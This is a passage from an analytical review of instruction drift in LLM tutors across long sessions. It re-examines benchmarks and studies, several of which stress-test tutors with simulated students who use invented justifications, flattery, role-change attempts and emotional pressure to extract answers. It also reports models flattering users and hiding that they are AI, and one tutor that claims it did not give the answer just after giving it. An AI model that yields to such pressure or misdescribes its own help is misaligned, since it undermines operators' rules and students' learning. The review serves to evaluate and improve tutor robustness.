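where qₜ stands for the test model's probabilities and pₜ for the reference model's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. A simple equation then describes how the divergence changes from one round to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g(Dₜ) is the systematic change, ηₜ is random variation that never exceeds some size ε, and δₜ is the effect of a reminder, which is zero if there is none. The equilibrium D* is the divergence at which the expected change is zero. If g is negative above D* and positive below it, the model tends to return to D* after a disturbance. Dongre and colleagues express this as a bound:

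|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

The number λ lies between 0 and 1, so the first term, which reflects the starting point, shrinks as the conversation continues. This leaves the second term, which is random variation reduced by the average strength of the reminders, δ̄. When reminders are stronger than the variation, the bound can't hold literally, because its right-hand side eventually becomes negative and a distance can't be negative. Dongre and colleagues offer the bound as an aid to interpretation and don't claim that it describes all models.

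To estimate the equilibrium, they fit a straight line to the changes they observed:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b × Dₜ + noise, which gives D* = −a / b

For Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the estimated equilibrium was 20.4.

The data came from two settings. In one, over eight rounds, models rewrote a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal tone and within a word limit, while the user pushed increasingly hard for a chatty style and personal anecdotes. In the other, models played customers who wanted to exchange a product or book a flight, in conversations of about ten rounds. Divergence fluctuated in both settings but did not climb steadily.

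In the customer conversations, the researchers restated the goal in the fourth and seventh rounds. With these reminders, average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, depending on the model, and a judge model's rating of how well the customers kept to their goals rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. The estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B.

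The fitted lines are also weaker evidence of a stabilising force than they appear. If divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, with each round independent of the last, a lower value would usually follow an unusually high one because most values are lower, and the regression would give b = −1. Without reminders, the estimates for the three models in this analysis were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43, which fit random fluctuation about as well as a pull back towards equilibrium. With reminders, the estimate for LLaMA-3.1-8B was −2.44. Each round then multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + b, or −1.44, so the fitted equation predicts ever-larger swings.

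A model can also follow an instruction and still score badly on divergence from GPT-4.1 because it words its reply differently. In one example from the rewriting task, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept within the word limit in the first round, exceeded it in the second and third, and returned to it after a reminder in the fourth. For a tutor, a record of whether the model followed the rules in each round would be more informative than the divergence.

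The experiments do support the conclusion that any trend was too small to stand out over eight to ten rounds. This is compatible with SEQUOR's results. If the average loss of 26 points with one constraint were spread evenly over 50 rounds, it would come to about half a point per round, or 5 points by the tenth, which a small study could easily miss.

*DIAL* (2026) provides a more direct comparison over ten rounds. It tests a method that controls how strongly a model expresses a requested concept and acts on every token the model writes. Even so, replies in rounds 2 to 10 scored 0.65 points lower than replies to the same requests asked on their own, a drop that harder questions can't explain. By the tenth round, the overall score was 0.75, while a version trained on long contexts stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

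### Models released in the second half of 2026

Most tests of newer models in longer conversations measure something other than drift from instructions. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models flatter users, claim to have feelings or fail to disclose that they are AI. Its 26 models include four from September 2026: xAI's Grok 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of checks on opening replies and 20.1% in conversations of two to five rounds. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and 24.0%.

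These increases are not evidence of erosion. In the longer conversations, a model failed a check if any of its replies broke the rule, so it had more chances to fail. Two independent replies with a 13.8% risk each would produce a failure rate of 26%. Huang and colleagues also selected conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean and a later one was not, so the later messages were more likely to cause failures. They tested the models' ordinary behavior, without giving them an operator's instruction to follow.

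The rankings are more useful. Claude Opus 4.6 came sixth on opening replies and fourteenth in the longer conversations. *UserSWE* (2026) found a similar change in rankings among coding agents working with a simulated user for up to eight rounds. Claude Fable 5.1 had solved the most tasks after the first round, but GPT-6 Astra went from last of the four leading agents through the third round to first by the eighth. The number of tasks solved doesn't measure whether a model keeps to its instructions, but both results are reasons not to choose a tutor's model by the quality of its first reply.

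Neither test asked a model to keep a system-prompt instruction for ten rounds or more. SEQUOR's figures may therefore overstate how much the newest models decline, and an operator who uses one will have to measure its decline directly.

### What to expect in ten rounds and in fifty

Both lengths are realistic for tutoring. Most chats in the cybersecurity course were shorter than ten rounds, while the online sessions between human tutors and schoolchildren averaged far more than fifty.

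The shape of the decline matters more in some sessions than in others. Suppose a tutor follows its instruction in 95% of its first replies. The table gives the expected number of replies that break the instruction under four assumptions about how that rate changes. The second and third rows use the single-constraint losses from SEQUOR, spread evenly over 50 rounds. The last row is an invented case in which drift levels off early.

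| Compliance after the first reply | Breaches in 10 rounds | Breaches in 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 95% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Falls steadily by 10.5 points, as with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Falls steadily by 26 points, the average in SEQUOR | 0.7 | 9.0 |
| Falls to 85% by round 4, then stays there | 1.3 | 7.3 |

In a ten-round session, a steady decline in how well the tutor follows its instructions adds very few breaches to those it would commit anyway. An early drop that later levels off adds more. In a fifty-round session, the average steady decline adds more breaches than the early drop, bringing the total to more than three times that of a tutor with no decline.

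The length of a test also determines what a tester can detect. If compliance fell at the average rate in SEQUOR, the share of replies that break the instruction would rise from 5% in the first round to about 10% in the tenth and 31% in the fiftieth. By the sample-size formula for two proportions, a tester would need more than 450 conversations at each length to detect the change by the tenth round, but only about 30 to detect it by the fiftieth. Comparing the tenth round with the fiftieth would show whether the decline had continued or levelled off, and a tester would need about 50 conversations at each length to detect a decline of this size.

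## Which tutoring behaviours weaken first as a session lengthens

As a tutor follows its instructions less, it might ask fewer questions, write longer replies, do steps for the student or make more mistakes in the subject. Tests that had models speak French, play vampires or avoid pronouns can't show which of these changes to expect, because none of them scored teaching.

Several studies have scored tutoring behaviour in sessions where students answer the tutor or ask ordinary questions, without trying to extract the answer. Only one of them measured both restraint (how well the tutor limits its help) and subject knowledge in the same replies at more than one turn. That test covered one model, OpenAI's GPT-5, at two turns. The model gave away more of the solution in its later replies, while its grasp of the mathematics held up. None of the studies tracked the tutor's questions, reply length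 and restraint together from turn to turn, so they don't show the order in which these three weaken.

### Spanish tutors that drifted towards the same level

Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, tested whether an LLM tutor keeps its Spanish at the level set in its system prompt. The levels came from the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), a six-step scale on which A1 is beginner, B1 intermediate and C1 advanced. The tutor also had instructions to ask questions naturally, correct mistakes and explain them in detail, and write only in Spanish.

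Four open-weight models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each held 30 nine-round conversations at each of the three levels, for a total of 360. In each conversation, the same model played both the tutor and the student, with a separate chat history for each role. The student opened every conversation with "Hola".

Software then calculated six measures for each tutor message. Three were readability formulas for Spanish, which combine sentence length and word length and give easier texts higher scores. The others were the number of tokens, the distance between grammatically linked words, and how improbable the text was according to another language model. The table shows one readability score, Fernández Huerta, and the message length, both averaged over all nine rounds.

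| Model | Readability, A1 | Readability, C1 | Tokens per message, A1 | Tokens per message, C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 80 | 115 | 238 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97 | 81 | 93 | 256 |
| Mistral 7B | 92 | 79 | 163 | 251 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 101 | 88 | 100 | 266 |

The prompts clearly had an effect, and B1 fell between the other two levels. But the C1 tutors probably never wrote at an advanced level, since a score of about 80 suits Spanish schoolchildren of around eleven. That fault appeared in the average and has nothing to do with conversation length.

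As the conversations went on, the tutors' messages became longer and harder to read at all three levels, and the gaps between the levels narrowed. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call this "alignment drift" and interpret it as a return to unconstrained behaviour. Harder text moves the tutor away from its instruction at A1 but closer to it at C1, so only the change at the lower levels looks like erosion.

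The size of the drift is unknown. The narrowing appears only in graphs, because the statistical models compare the levels without including the round. They estimate the average readability gap between A1 and C1 at 12 to 17 points, but not how much of it disappeared by the ninth round. The conversations are public, so anyone can estimate this by fitting a model with an interaction between level and round.

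The narrowing gap between levels is still better evidence than the rise in difficulty. Each tutor's first message was a greeting in reply to "Hola", so later messages would be longer and harder under almost any prompt. Comparing the levels within each round removes most of that effect, because all three tutors started from the same greeting.

Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan acknowledge that the student may have caused some of the drift. The student's prompt described someone learning Spanish but gave no level, so a tutor for beginners could end up talking to a fluent partner and adapt. They expect similar drift with human students, because models have also drifted from their system prompts in conversations with real users in other fields. A fourth set of tutors with no level in their prompt would have helped show whether the other three were approaching the model's default or the student's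 way of writing.

The study shows less about which behaviours weaken first than it could have. Reply length and language level both changed within nine rounds, but the researchers did not count the tutors' questions or corrections. They also replaced any reply that contained English or Chinese before the conversation continued. Most of these replies came from A1 tutors that had added English translations in brackets. Replacing them kept other languages from affecting the readability scores, but it also removed the breaches of the Spanish-only rule. A record of when those breaches occurred would have shown whether that rule weakened before or after the tutors' control of difficulty.

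### GPT-5's second and third replies

*MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 770 maths problems built from instructional videos. The model sees images of a student's unfinished handwritten solution and writes a three-part reply that states the key observation, names the operation it calls for, and carries out that operation. The prompt limits the reply to the next step, so the tutor may divide both sides by 2 if that is the next step, but it may not carry on to later ones. Doing that division for the student would break the University of Newcastle's Socratic prompt.

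A judge model scores each reply 0 or 1 on six criteria. The criterion closest to restraint is "solution scope control", which a reply passes only if it gives focused help with the current step.

Most of the benchmark consists of single replies. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues extended some problems to a second and third turn and tested GPT-5 on them, with 168 replies at the second turn and 82 at the third. Of the 250 student messages, 182 moved the solution forward, 63 asked for clarification or explored another aspect, and 5 asked for a deeper justification. The last column gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published scores as if all replies were independent.

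| Criterion | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Change in points | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key observation ("insight") | 0.87 | 0.91 | +4 | −5 to +12 |
| Choice of operation | 0.84 | 0.88 | +4 | −6 to +12 |
| Carrying out the operation | 0.82 | 0.84 | +2 | −9 to +11 |
| Solution scope control | 0.18 | 0.09 | −9 | −17 to 0 |
| Brevity | 0.76 | 0.72 | −4 | −16 to +7 |
| Coherence | 1.00 | 0.96 | −4 | −10 to 0 |

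The pass rate for scope control roughly halved, from about 30 of 168 replies to 7 of 82. The interval for the change just includes zero, so the fall is only suggestive. The rise in insight could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that insight did not fall much than that GPT-5 understood the problems better as the session went on.

The larger problem is that scope control was poor from the start. By the second turn, GPT-5 was already going too far in 82% of its replies. Most of its failure to hold back therefore came before the change that Yang and colleagues describe, so reminders late in the session would have little restraint left to preserve.

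GPT-5 scored 0.36 for scope control in the benchmark's main test of single replies, but this score isn't directly comparable with the two later ones, even though the three seem to halve with each turn. The first score comes from all 770 problems, with images and no question from the student, while the later ones come from a subset in which the student asks something. Yang and colleagues don't report a first-turn score for that subset.

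The second and third turns aren't fully comparable either. The third turn has only about half as many replies, and the published results don't separate the problems that continued from those that stopped. A student who has taken another step is also closer to the solution. With only one or two steps left, a little extra help gives away the answer, while the same help earlier would have left work to do. Comparing scores for the same problems at both turns, grouped by the number of steps remaining, would address both issues.

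Yang and colleagues highlight requests for a deeper justification, where scope control was 0.00. They conclude that the model fails to withhold the answer when a student wants to know why a step works. The score is based on five replies. GPT-5 passed 15% of the time overall, and if that rate were the same for every question, it would fail all five about 44% of the time.

### Steady scores in TutorCaseBench

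*TutorCaseBench* (2026) seems to point the other way. Its dialogues come from published case studies of students with learning or behavioural difficulties, and each ends with the student refusing a task, becoming upset, losing focus or otherwise struggling. The tested model writes one response. A judge model passes the response if it matches at least one intervention that, according to the case study, helped that student.

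The standard dialogues have six turns. To check whether length mattered, the researchers took 130 of their 518 student profiles and generated new dialogues with four and eight turns. The overall success rates were 45.8% with four turns, 46.6% with six and 46.8% with eight, and the eleven models ranked in nearly the same order.

This design is good for studying length in one respect, because the models had no influence on the earlier turns and the student's difficulty was the same in each version. However, several of its features would hide erosion. Another model wrote all the earlier tutor turns and kept them neutral, so small lapses could not build on each other. The scored response was the tutor's third, fourth or fifth, a narrow range. At the average single-constraint loss that Canaverde and colleagues measured, about half a point per round, a tutor's score would fall by only about one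 point over two extra rounds.

The score also doesn't measure how much of the work a response does for the student, because any response that uses a suitable strategy passes. One student in the case studies read "5 times more" as an addition, and the documented remedy was to use simpler words such as "double" or "triple". A tutor could use those words, then give the answer, and still pass. Nearly half of the items in the full benchmark ask for a plan of support over several weeks instead of a tutor's reply.

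*TutorCaseBench* suggests that models' ability to choose suitable support stays about the same between the third reply and the fifth. Like GPT-5's steady insight score, this is evidence about models' knowledge, and it neither supports nor contradicts a loss of restraint.

### How often the Boston University tutor gave answers away

*On the Helpfulness of a Zero-Shot Socratic Tutor* (Gold and Geng, 2024) describes a GPT-4 homework tutor given to 127 students in a data science course at Boston University. The tutor had the assignments and their solutions in its prompt, but according to the abstract it "only rarely directly leaked the solution".

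The researchers drew a random sample of 160 sessions and divided them into 347 interactions, each about one homework problem. An independent coder rated every interaction for leakage from 0 to 3. The tutor gave out the complete answer in 42 interactions (12%) and the main idea of the problem in another 67 (19%), almost a third in total.

In Gold and Geng's study, the tutor mostly either withheld the solution or gave away its central point. Few interactions were close to the average rating they emphasise, 0.86, which is just below the level of a minor leak. If that average covers all 347 interactions, it implies that about 200 had no leak and only about 40 had a minor one.

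Neither the abstract nor the higher figures can show whether leakage increased during a session. The coder gave each interaction one rating, so a leak in the first reply looks the same as a leak in the tenth. The software also repeated the tutoring instruction with every student message, telling GPT-4 to "answer with a single question that you haven't asked before" and not to answer the homework problem directly. The logs therefore can't show what would have happened if the instruction had appeared only at the start.

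Coding the same transcripts reply by reply would make them much more useful. Many sessions covered several problems, so a coder could compare the tutor's first reply on the first problem with its first reply on the third. The student would be in a similar position each time, just starting a new problem.

The logs include one change over time, which took place over a semester. The coder rated 6% of interactions as unhelpful before the first midterm exam and 13% afterwards, an increase Gold and Geng attribute to harder assignments. Each session began with an empty history, so erosion is not a plausible explanation.

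### What would show an order

To find out which behaviour weakens first, a tester has to score every behaviour at every turn, including the turns after the first breach. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by means of a Socratic Chatbot* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2024) includes a conversation with a tutor, built on Meta's Llama 2, that had to ask one short question in each reply. It did so in its first reply, but the second contained no question, the third contained three and the fourth two. A test that ended at the first breach would suggest that the tutor had stopped asking questions, when it went on to ask too many.

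Favero and colleagues report five scores for each turn, but all of them rate the simulated student's replies, so they contain almost no information about whether the tutor kept to its role. The scores rise over the five turns of each conversation. Four of them compare everything the student has said so far with a model answer, and a longer text will usually cover more of that answer. The fifth is a language model's rating of the student's critical thinking.

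The order in which rules first break can also suggest erosion where there is none. Suppose a tutor has a constant 10% chance of leaving out its question at any turn and a constant 2% chance of stating the answer. The missing question will come first in 83% of conversations and the stated answer in 15%, with both occurring in the same reply in the rest. The question rule is harder for this tutor to follow, but neither behaviour weakens as the session lengthens. A tester who looked only at which rule broke first might conclude that the tutor stops asking questions before it stops withholding answers.

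Comparing changes in compliance avoids that mistake but raises another problem, because the behaviours have different units. Reply length is a number of words, while questioning is a share of replies. One solution is to measure how much of the instruction's original effect remains. Let xₖ be the tutor's average on some behaviour at turn k, and dₖ the average for the same model at the same turn without a tutoring instruction. The share of the effect that remains is

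Rₖ = (xₖ − dₖ) / (x₁ − d₁)

A value of 1 means that the instruction makes as much difference as it did at the start, and 0 means that the tutor behaves as if it had no instruction. Here is an invented example:

| Behaviour | Turn 1, with and without the instruction | Turn 20, with and without the instruction | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply length | 40 and 160 words | 80 and 160 words | 67% |
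| Replies that ask for the student's next step | 95% and 35% | 65% and 35% | 50% |
| Replies that take a step for the student | 5% and 75% | 26% and 75% | 70% |

The replies have doubled in length and the tutor takes steps for the student five times as often, but the instruction has lost the largest share of its effect on questioning. To rank the behaviours by how early they weaken, the tester could choose a threshold in advance, such as 80% of the effect remaining, and find the turn at which each behaviour first falls below it. Resampling whole conversations would show how certain the ranking is.

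The model without the tutoring instruction needs to write all its own replies. If it continued a history of good Socratic tutoring, it would probably imitate that history, and dₖ would move towards xₖ. The instruction would then seem to have lost its effect even though the tutor was still asking questions and giving hints.

Questions also need a careful definition. The useful measure is whether a question leaves the student a step to work out. Counting question marks would give a high score to a tutor that explains a whole solution and closes with "Does that make sense?" It would also have given a high score to the tutor in early trials at Boston University, which sometimes repeated the same question over and over and kept asking when it should have stopped. To measure telling, the tester can list the steps of each solution beforehand and record whether the tutor or the student supplies each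 one.

Real tutoring sessions of the right length already exist. For *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) compared human tutoring with tutoring by 13 AI systems in one-hour sessions on questions like those in the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. They have released the anonymised data. In their analysis, a tutor gets credit for each of six teaching behaviours that appears at least once in a transcript, so one that asks for an explanation in its second message and never again gets the same credit for that behaviour as one that asks throughout the hour.

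Someone could rescore those transcripts turn by turn for questions, length and telling. Northcutt and colleagues deliberately gave the systems little guidance on how to teach, so the results would mostly describe how default teaching changes over an hour. They would still provide useful, realistic values of dₖ for the calculation above.

### Whether restraint weakens while knowledge holds

Restraint in giving help will probably weaken before subject knowledge, because restraint depends on the tutoring instruction, while a model can solve an equation without one. If the instruction loses influence, the tutor should give more help but remain just as good at algebra. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found something similar when models played fictional characters. The characters' personalities faded while the models' answers to general questions improved.

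GPT-5's later replies in *MMTutorBench* allow a rough test of this hypothesis. Between the second and third turns, scope control fell by 9 points and insight rose by 4, a difference of 13 points. If the two scores vary independently, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 2 to 25 points. This is clearer evidence for the hypothesis than the fall in scope control alone. A bigger worry than chance is that students may have been nearer the answer at the third turn. That could produce the same pattern, since their problems would be easier for GPT-5 to understand and finish.

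The coherence score is an awkward exception. The judge marks a reply as coherent if it is logically consistent and factually accurate, so the score partly reflects knowledge of the subject. All 168 replies passed at the second turn, but 3 of the 82 failed at the third. Three failures are too few to establish a decline, but they are a reason to measure accuracy separately rather than assume it holds.

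Other results show a wide gap between knowledge and restraint in single replies. They don't support the hypothesis that the gap widens during a session, because a tutor can have this gap from its first reply and keep it unchanged for an hour. On 66 of the *MMTutorBench* problems, the study mode of OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored higher than the ordinary version for insight (0.62 against 0.53) but lower for scope control (0.11 against 0.29). Human experts scored 0.97 on both. *TACT* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested English tutoring with single replies in 78 situations. GPT-5.5 scored 0.97 out of 1 for accurate language teaching and 0.62 for leaving the learner's work to the learner.

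A proper test would therefore estimate a trend for each behaviour. For behaviour b at round t, the tester could fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = α_b + β_b × t + effects of the problem and the student

where p is the chance that a reply meets the standard. The starting level α_b absorbs any gap that exists at the outset, and β_b measures how compliance changes from there. The hypothesis predicts a negative β for restraint and a β close to zero for accuracy. If both fell together, the tutor would be getting worse in general, and a fault specific to the tutoring instruction would be a poor explanation.

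A few hundred conversations at each length would be enough for such a test. Suppose restraint falls from 80% of replies at round 5 to 70% at round 40, while accuracy stays at 95%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the fall in restraint, a tester would need about 290 conversations at each length. To have the same chance of showing that restraint fell further than accuracy, the tester would need about 365. If accuracy did not change in a sample of that size, the tester could rule out a fall of more than about 3 percentage points.

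## Students who keep asking for the answer

In the tests described so far, students answered the tutor's questions or asked ordinary ones of their own. Real students sometimes just want the answer and keep asking for it. In tests with simulated students, this pressure often makes open-weight models break the tutoring instructions in their prompts. These tests don't show whether a long session itself makes a tutor easier to persuade, because a student with more turns has more chances to succeed, and in two of the three main tests the requests also become more forceful as the conversation goes on.

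### Six kinds of pressure

*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) tested tutors on 240 maths word problems, 60 at each of four difficulty levels. The system prompt gave the tutor the answer, told it to guide the student without revealing that answer, and warned that the student would try to persuade it. The prompt didn't require a question in every reply, so the test covers only the ban on revealing the final answer.

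Three of the six tutors were general models working from the prompt: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Researchers had already fine-tuned the other three for teaching. In the main comparison, software picked each student message at random from a list written for one kind of pressure. The conversation stopped when the tutor gave the answer.

| Kind of pressure | What the student does | Average leakage, six tutors |
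|---|---|---|
| Invented justification | Makes up a reason why the tutor has to reveal the answer | 74% |
| Rapport | Uses praise and trust to encourage the tutor to share it | 67% |
| Reframed request | Presents the answer as a reasonable step towards something else | 66% |
| Deliberate wrong answer | States a false answer so that the tutor will correct it | 64% |
| Direct demand | Asks bluntly for the answer | 50% |
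| Emotional appeal | Expresses distress or urgency | 47% |

Invented justifications also worked fastest. In conversations where the tutor eventually gave the answer, it did so after an average of 5.13 turns with invented justifications, compared with 9.70 with emotional appeals.

The tutors differed widely, which the averages don't show. When students demanded the answer directly, Qwen-7B leaked it in 77% of conversations and Qwen-32B in only 6%. But when students invented justifications, Qwen-32B leaked it in 71% of conversations. An operator who tested Qwen-32B only with direct demands would wrongly conclude that it was safe to use.

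A tutor can also do most of a student's work before this test records a leak. Software first checks each reply for the digits of the answer, and a judge model then decides whether the tutor has disclosed it. The judge's agreement with human raters was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the comparison used only 30 examples.

In one printed conversation, the student has to add up three catches of fish. The student works out the second catch, then asks for the total. The tutor supplies the third catch, lists all three numbers and asks the student to add them. When the student asks again, the tutor adds them and says that it didn't just give the answer, because it showed the steps. The test records a leak only in that last reply. Under Kadir's definition of leakage, which includes decisive calculations, the tutor broke its instruction one reply earlier.

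### Simulated students who solve the problem themselves

Testers often simulate a difficult student by telling a language model to behave like one. Zhao and colleagues found that this can make a tutor look much better at withholding answers than it is. They told Qwen-7B to do everything possible to get the answer from the tutor without stating the answer itself. In conversations with a Qwen-32B tutor, this simulated student stated the correct answer 75% of the time, while the tutor gave it away 4% of the time.

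The researchers then tried three stronger versions of the student. The first reasoned about its approach before each message. The second had help from other models, which checked its messages for the answer and rewrote them if necessary. The third was a version of Qwen-7B fine-tuned on simulated conversations about 1,000 other problems, in which the student used a randomly chosen kind of pressure at each turn. Each cell below gives the share of conversations in which the tutor leaked the answer, then the share in which the student stated it.

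| Simulated student | Llama-8B tutor | Qwen-7B tutor | Qwen-32B tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 10% and 64% | 14% and 61% | 4% and 75% |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 18% and 55% | 25% and 45% | 9% and 63% |
| Prompted, with messages checked | 27% and 41% | 48% and 27% | 13% and 56% |
| Fine-tuned | 34% and 4% | 82% and 2% | 70% and 3% |

A conversation also ended when the student stated the answer. With the prompted student and the Qwen-32B tutor, this happened after 5.76 turns on average, so most conversations ended before the student had pressed the tutor much. The 4% leakage rate is therefore weak evidence of how the tutor would respond to a student who kept asking.

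The prompted student had the correct answer in its prompt, so it may sometimes have repeated that answer instead of working it out. With the Qwen-7B tutor, it stated the answer to 78% of the easiest problems and 47% of the hardest, which suggests that it did solve many of the problems. A student that only repeated its prompt would have no obvious reason to do so more often on easy problems.

Scarlatos and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared simulated students with real ones in ordinary maths tutoring. A prompted GPT-4.1 made the same kind of move as the real student, such as giving an answer or asking for help, in about 50% of turns, and the best fine-tuned model did so in 68%. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their student to extract answers rather than to resemble real pupils. It is more persistent than their prompted student, but nobody has shown that it is more realistic.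 Its 70% leakage rate against Qwen-32B therefore measures how the tutor performs against a student trained to get the answer, and isn't an estimate of how often real sessions would leak it.

The same fine-tuned student was also effective outside maths. Against a Qwen-7B tutor, it obtained the answer in 88% of conversations about multiple-choice questions in philosophy, law, economics and health, and in 88% of those about programming exercises. The programming tutors often moved from hints to outlines, to pieces of code, and then to a complete program. In one conversation, the tutor said it couldn't provide the final answer but wrote out the whole working function in the same reply, so a test that checked only for refusals would have missed the failure.

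That sequence resembles erosion, but each additional piece of code also leaves less of the solution for the tutor to withhold. Testing whether the instruction had weakened would require introducing a new exercise late in the session, so that the tutor again had a whole solution to withhold.

### GPT-5 and hints that leave nothing to work out

OpenAI's GPT-5 leaked the answer much less often. With the same kind of prompt and the fine-tuned student, it did so in 4.58% of cases, equivalent to 11 of the 240 problems (95% confidence interval about 3% to 8%). These leaks came after 5.09 turns on average.

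Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Qwen2.5 72B leaked the answer in 80% of conversations with the same student, more than the 32-billion-parameter version. Both Qwen models are older than GPT-5 and were trained differently from it, so the comparison can't show which part of GPT-5's training helped. Zhao and colleagues also tested two changes to the tutor's software that substantially reduced leakage in the open-weight models.

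GPT-5 sometimes followed the rule but nearly gave away the answer. In one case, it told the student the answer was a whole number in a narrow range, such as between 9 and 11. The researchers didn't count this as leakage because the tutor had not stated the answer. Kadir would probably consider the hint too narrow.

This also helps explain how GPT-5 could get this result despite its poor scope control in *MMTutorBench*. There, GPT-5 had to limit how much of the solution it gave, which takes judgement at every step, whereas here it had to avoid stating a particular number in its prompt. A model can be good at the second task and still be bad at the first, so a low leakage rate is weak evidence that students are doing their own work.

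### Whether a steady risk explains the breaches

Shao and colleagues applied five kinds of pressure to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which they had prompted to tutor by asking questions. They tested each kind on 100 maths problems, for up to 16 turns. The tutor broke its instructions in 68% of conversations when the student asked directly for the answer, 61% when the student tried to extract it gradually, 36% when the student pretended to understand already, 34% when the student tried to change the tutor's role, and 33% when the student used emotional pressure.

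The researchers describe their subject as a tutor that gradually abandons guided inquiry under pressure. The 68% breach rate doesn't establish this, because a steady per-turn risk could produce it too. Solving (1 − h)¹⁶ = 0.32 for that risk, h, gives

h = 1 − 0.32^(1/16) ≈ 0.069

so the tutor would need a risk of about 7% at each turn. Among conversations that had a breach, the average first-breach turn would be

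1/h − 16 × 0.32 / 0.68 ≈ 7.0

The paper gives two averages for what appears to be the same test, 8.12 in one table and 7.12 in another. If the risk of a breach were steady, the average over 68 breaches would usually fall between about 6.0 and 8.1, so 7.12 is well within the expected range and 8.12 is at its edge.

If 8.12 is the correct average, the tutor may have become considerably easier to persuade as the conversation went on. A breach risk of 5.1% per turn in the first eight turns and 8.6% per turn in the last eight would also produce a 68% breach rate, with an average first breach at turn 8.1. An average of 7.12 would show no sign of such a change.

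The paper's inconsistent use of "turn" is less of a problem. In its worked example, a turn is a student message and the tutor's reply, so the tutor gets 16 replies. Elsewhere, the paper numbers each party's messages separately. If the 16-turn limit counted both parties' messages, the tutor had only eight replies, and the steady risk would be 13.3% per reply. The average first breach would then come at reply 3.8, or message 7.5, which is also close to the reported figures.

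The table shows the same calculation, with 16 tutor replies, for the prompted tutor's other results. It includes direct requests in four more subjects, with 100 problems per subject.

| Pressure and subject | Breach rate | Steady risk per turn | Predicted average first breach | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, maths | 68% | 6.9% | 7.0 | 7.12 or 8.12 |
| Direct requests, computer science | 60% | 5.6% | 7.3 | 7.41 |
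| Direct requests, physics | 64% | 6.2% | 7.2 | 6.83 |
| Direct requests, chemistry | 71% | 7.4% | 6.9 | 6.22 |
| Direct requests, biology | 69% | 7.1% | 7.0 | 6.38 |
| Gradual extraction, maths | 61% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 6.10 |
| Pretended understanding, maths | 36% | 2.8% | 7.9 | 4.10 |
| Attempted role change, maths | 34% | 2.6% | 7.9 | 4.30 |
| Emotional pressure, maths | 33% | 2.5% | 8.0 | 4.70 |

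A constant risk of a first breach fits the results for direct requests well in all five subjects. For the last three kinds of pressure, first breaches came much earlier than a constant risk would produce, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. The risk must have been highest near the start and lower among the conversations that continued, whereas erosion alone would make it rise as a conversation went on.

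These early breaches could come from differences between problems, since conversations about the problems whose answers the tutor gives away most easily would drop out first. Or a tutor that has already refused several times may copy its own refusals. The averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The definition of a breach may also contribute. Shao and colleagues required a guiding question in every reply, so a tutor that comforted an upset student without asking anything could fail on its first turn, even if it didn't reveal any of the solution. Breaking down first breaches by type would show how many of the early ones were like this.

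None of this rules out erosion, even for direct requests. The risk of a breach should rise over time as the student's requests escalate, but fall as the easily breached conversations drop out. If the two effects cancelled out, the average would look the same as if the risk were steady, and it couldn't show whether the tutor itself had changed.

The test had no cooperative student either, so it can't show how much of the 7% risk is due to pressure. The tutor might sometimes leave out its guiding question even when a student cooperates. If the estimate of a steady risk is right, the chance of at least one breach is about 19% after three direct requests and 30% after five. A tutor with that risk would breach its instruction with many students long before the sixteenth turn, even without erosion.

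The fixed lists of messages used by Zhao and colleagues are better suited to detecting erosion, because the student's requests don't become stronger over time. But the paper reports the average turn at which the answer leaked instead of the risk at each turn, and doesn't state the maximum length of a conversation. Without that limit, we also can't check whether the fine-tuned student's results fit a steady risk. That student got the answer from Qwen-32B in 70% of conversations, after 10.78 turns on average. A steady risk would predict an average of 8.6 turns if the limit were 20 and 12.6 if it were 30, so the leaks could have come either later or earlier than a steady risk predicts. The researchers have released their code, and counting the leaks at each turn in a new run would settle the question.

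The two studies also differ on which kind of pressure works best. Direct requests caused the most breaches in Qwen3-8B but were among the least effective across the six tutors in the other study. The studies used different models, prompts and definitions of failure, and only one of the simulated students adapted its requests. Emotional pressure had the lowest success rate in both studies, but in Qwen3-8B its rate was only three points below that of pretended understanding. An operator has little basis for testing only one kind of pressure and should include several.

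### What the SafeTutors headline measures

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on maths, physics and chemistry. According to the abstract, "pedagogical failures" rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in longer dialogues. A reader could easily take this to mean that tutors taught badly four times as often in longer dialogues.

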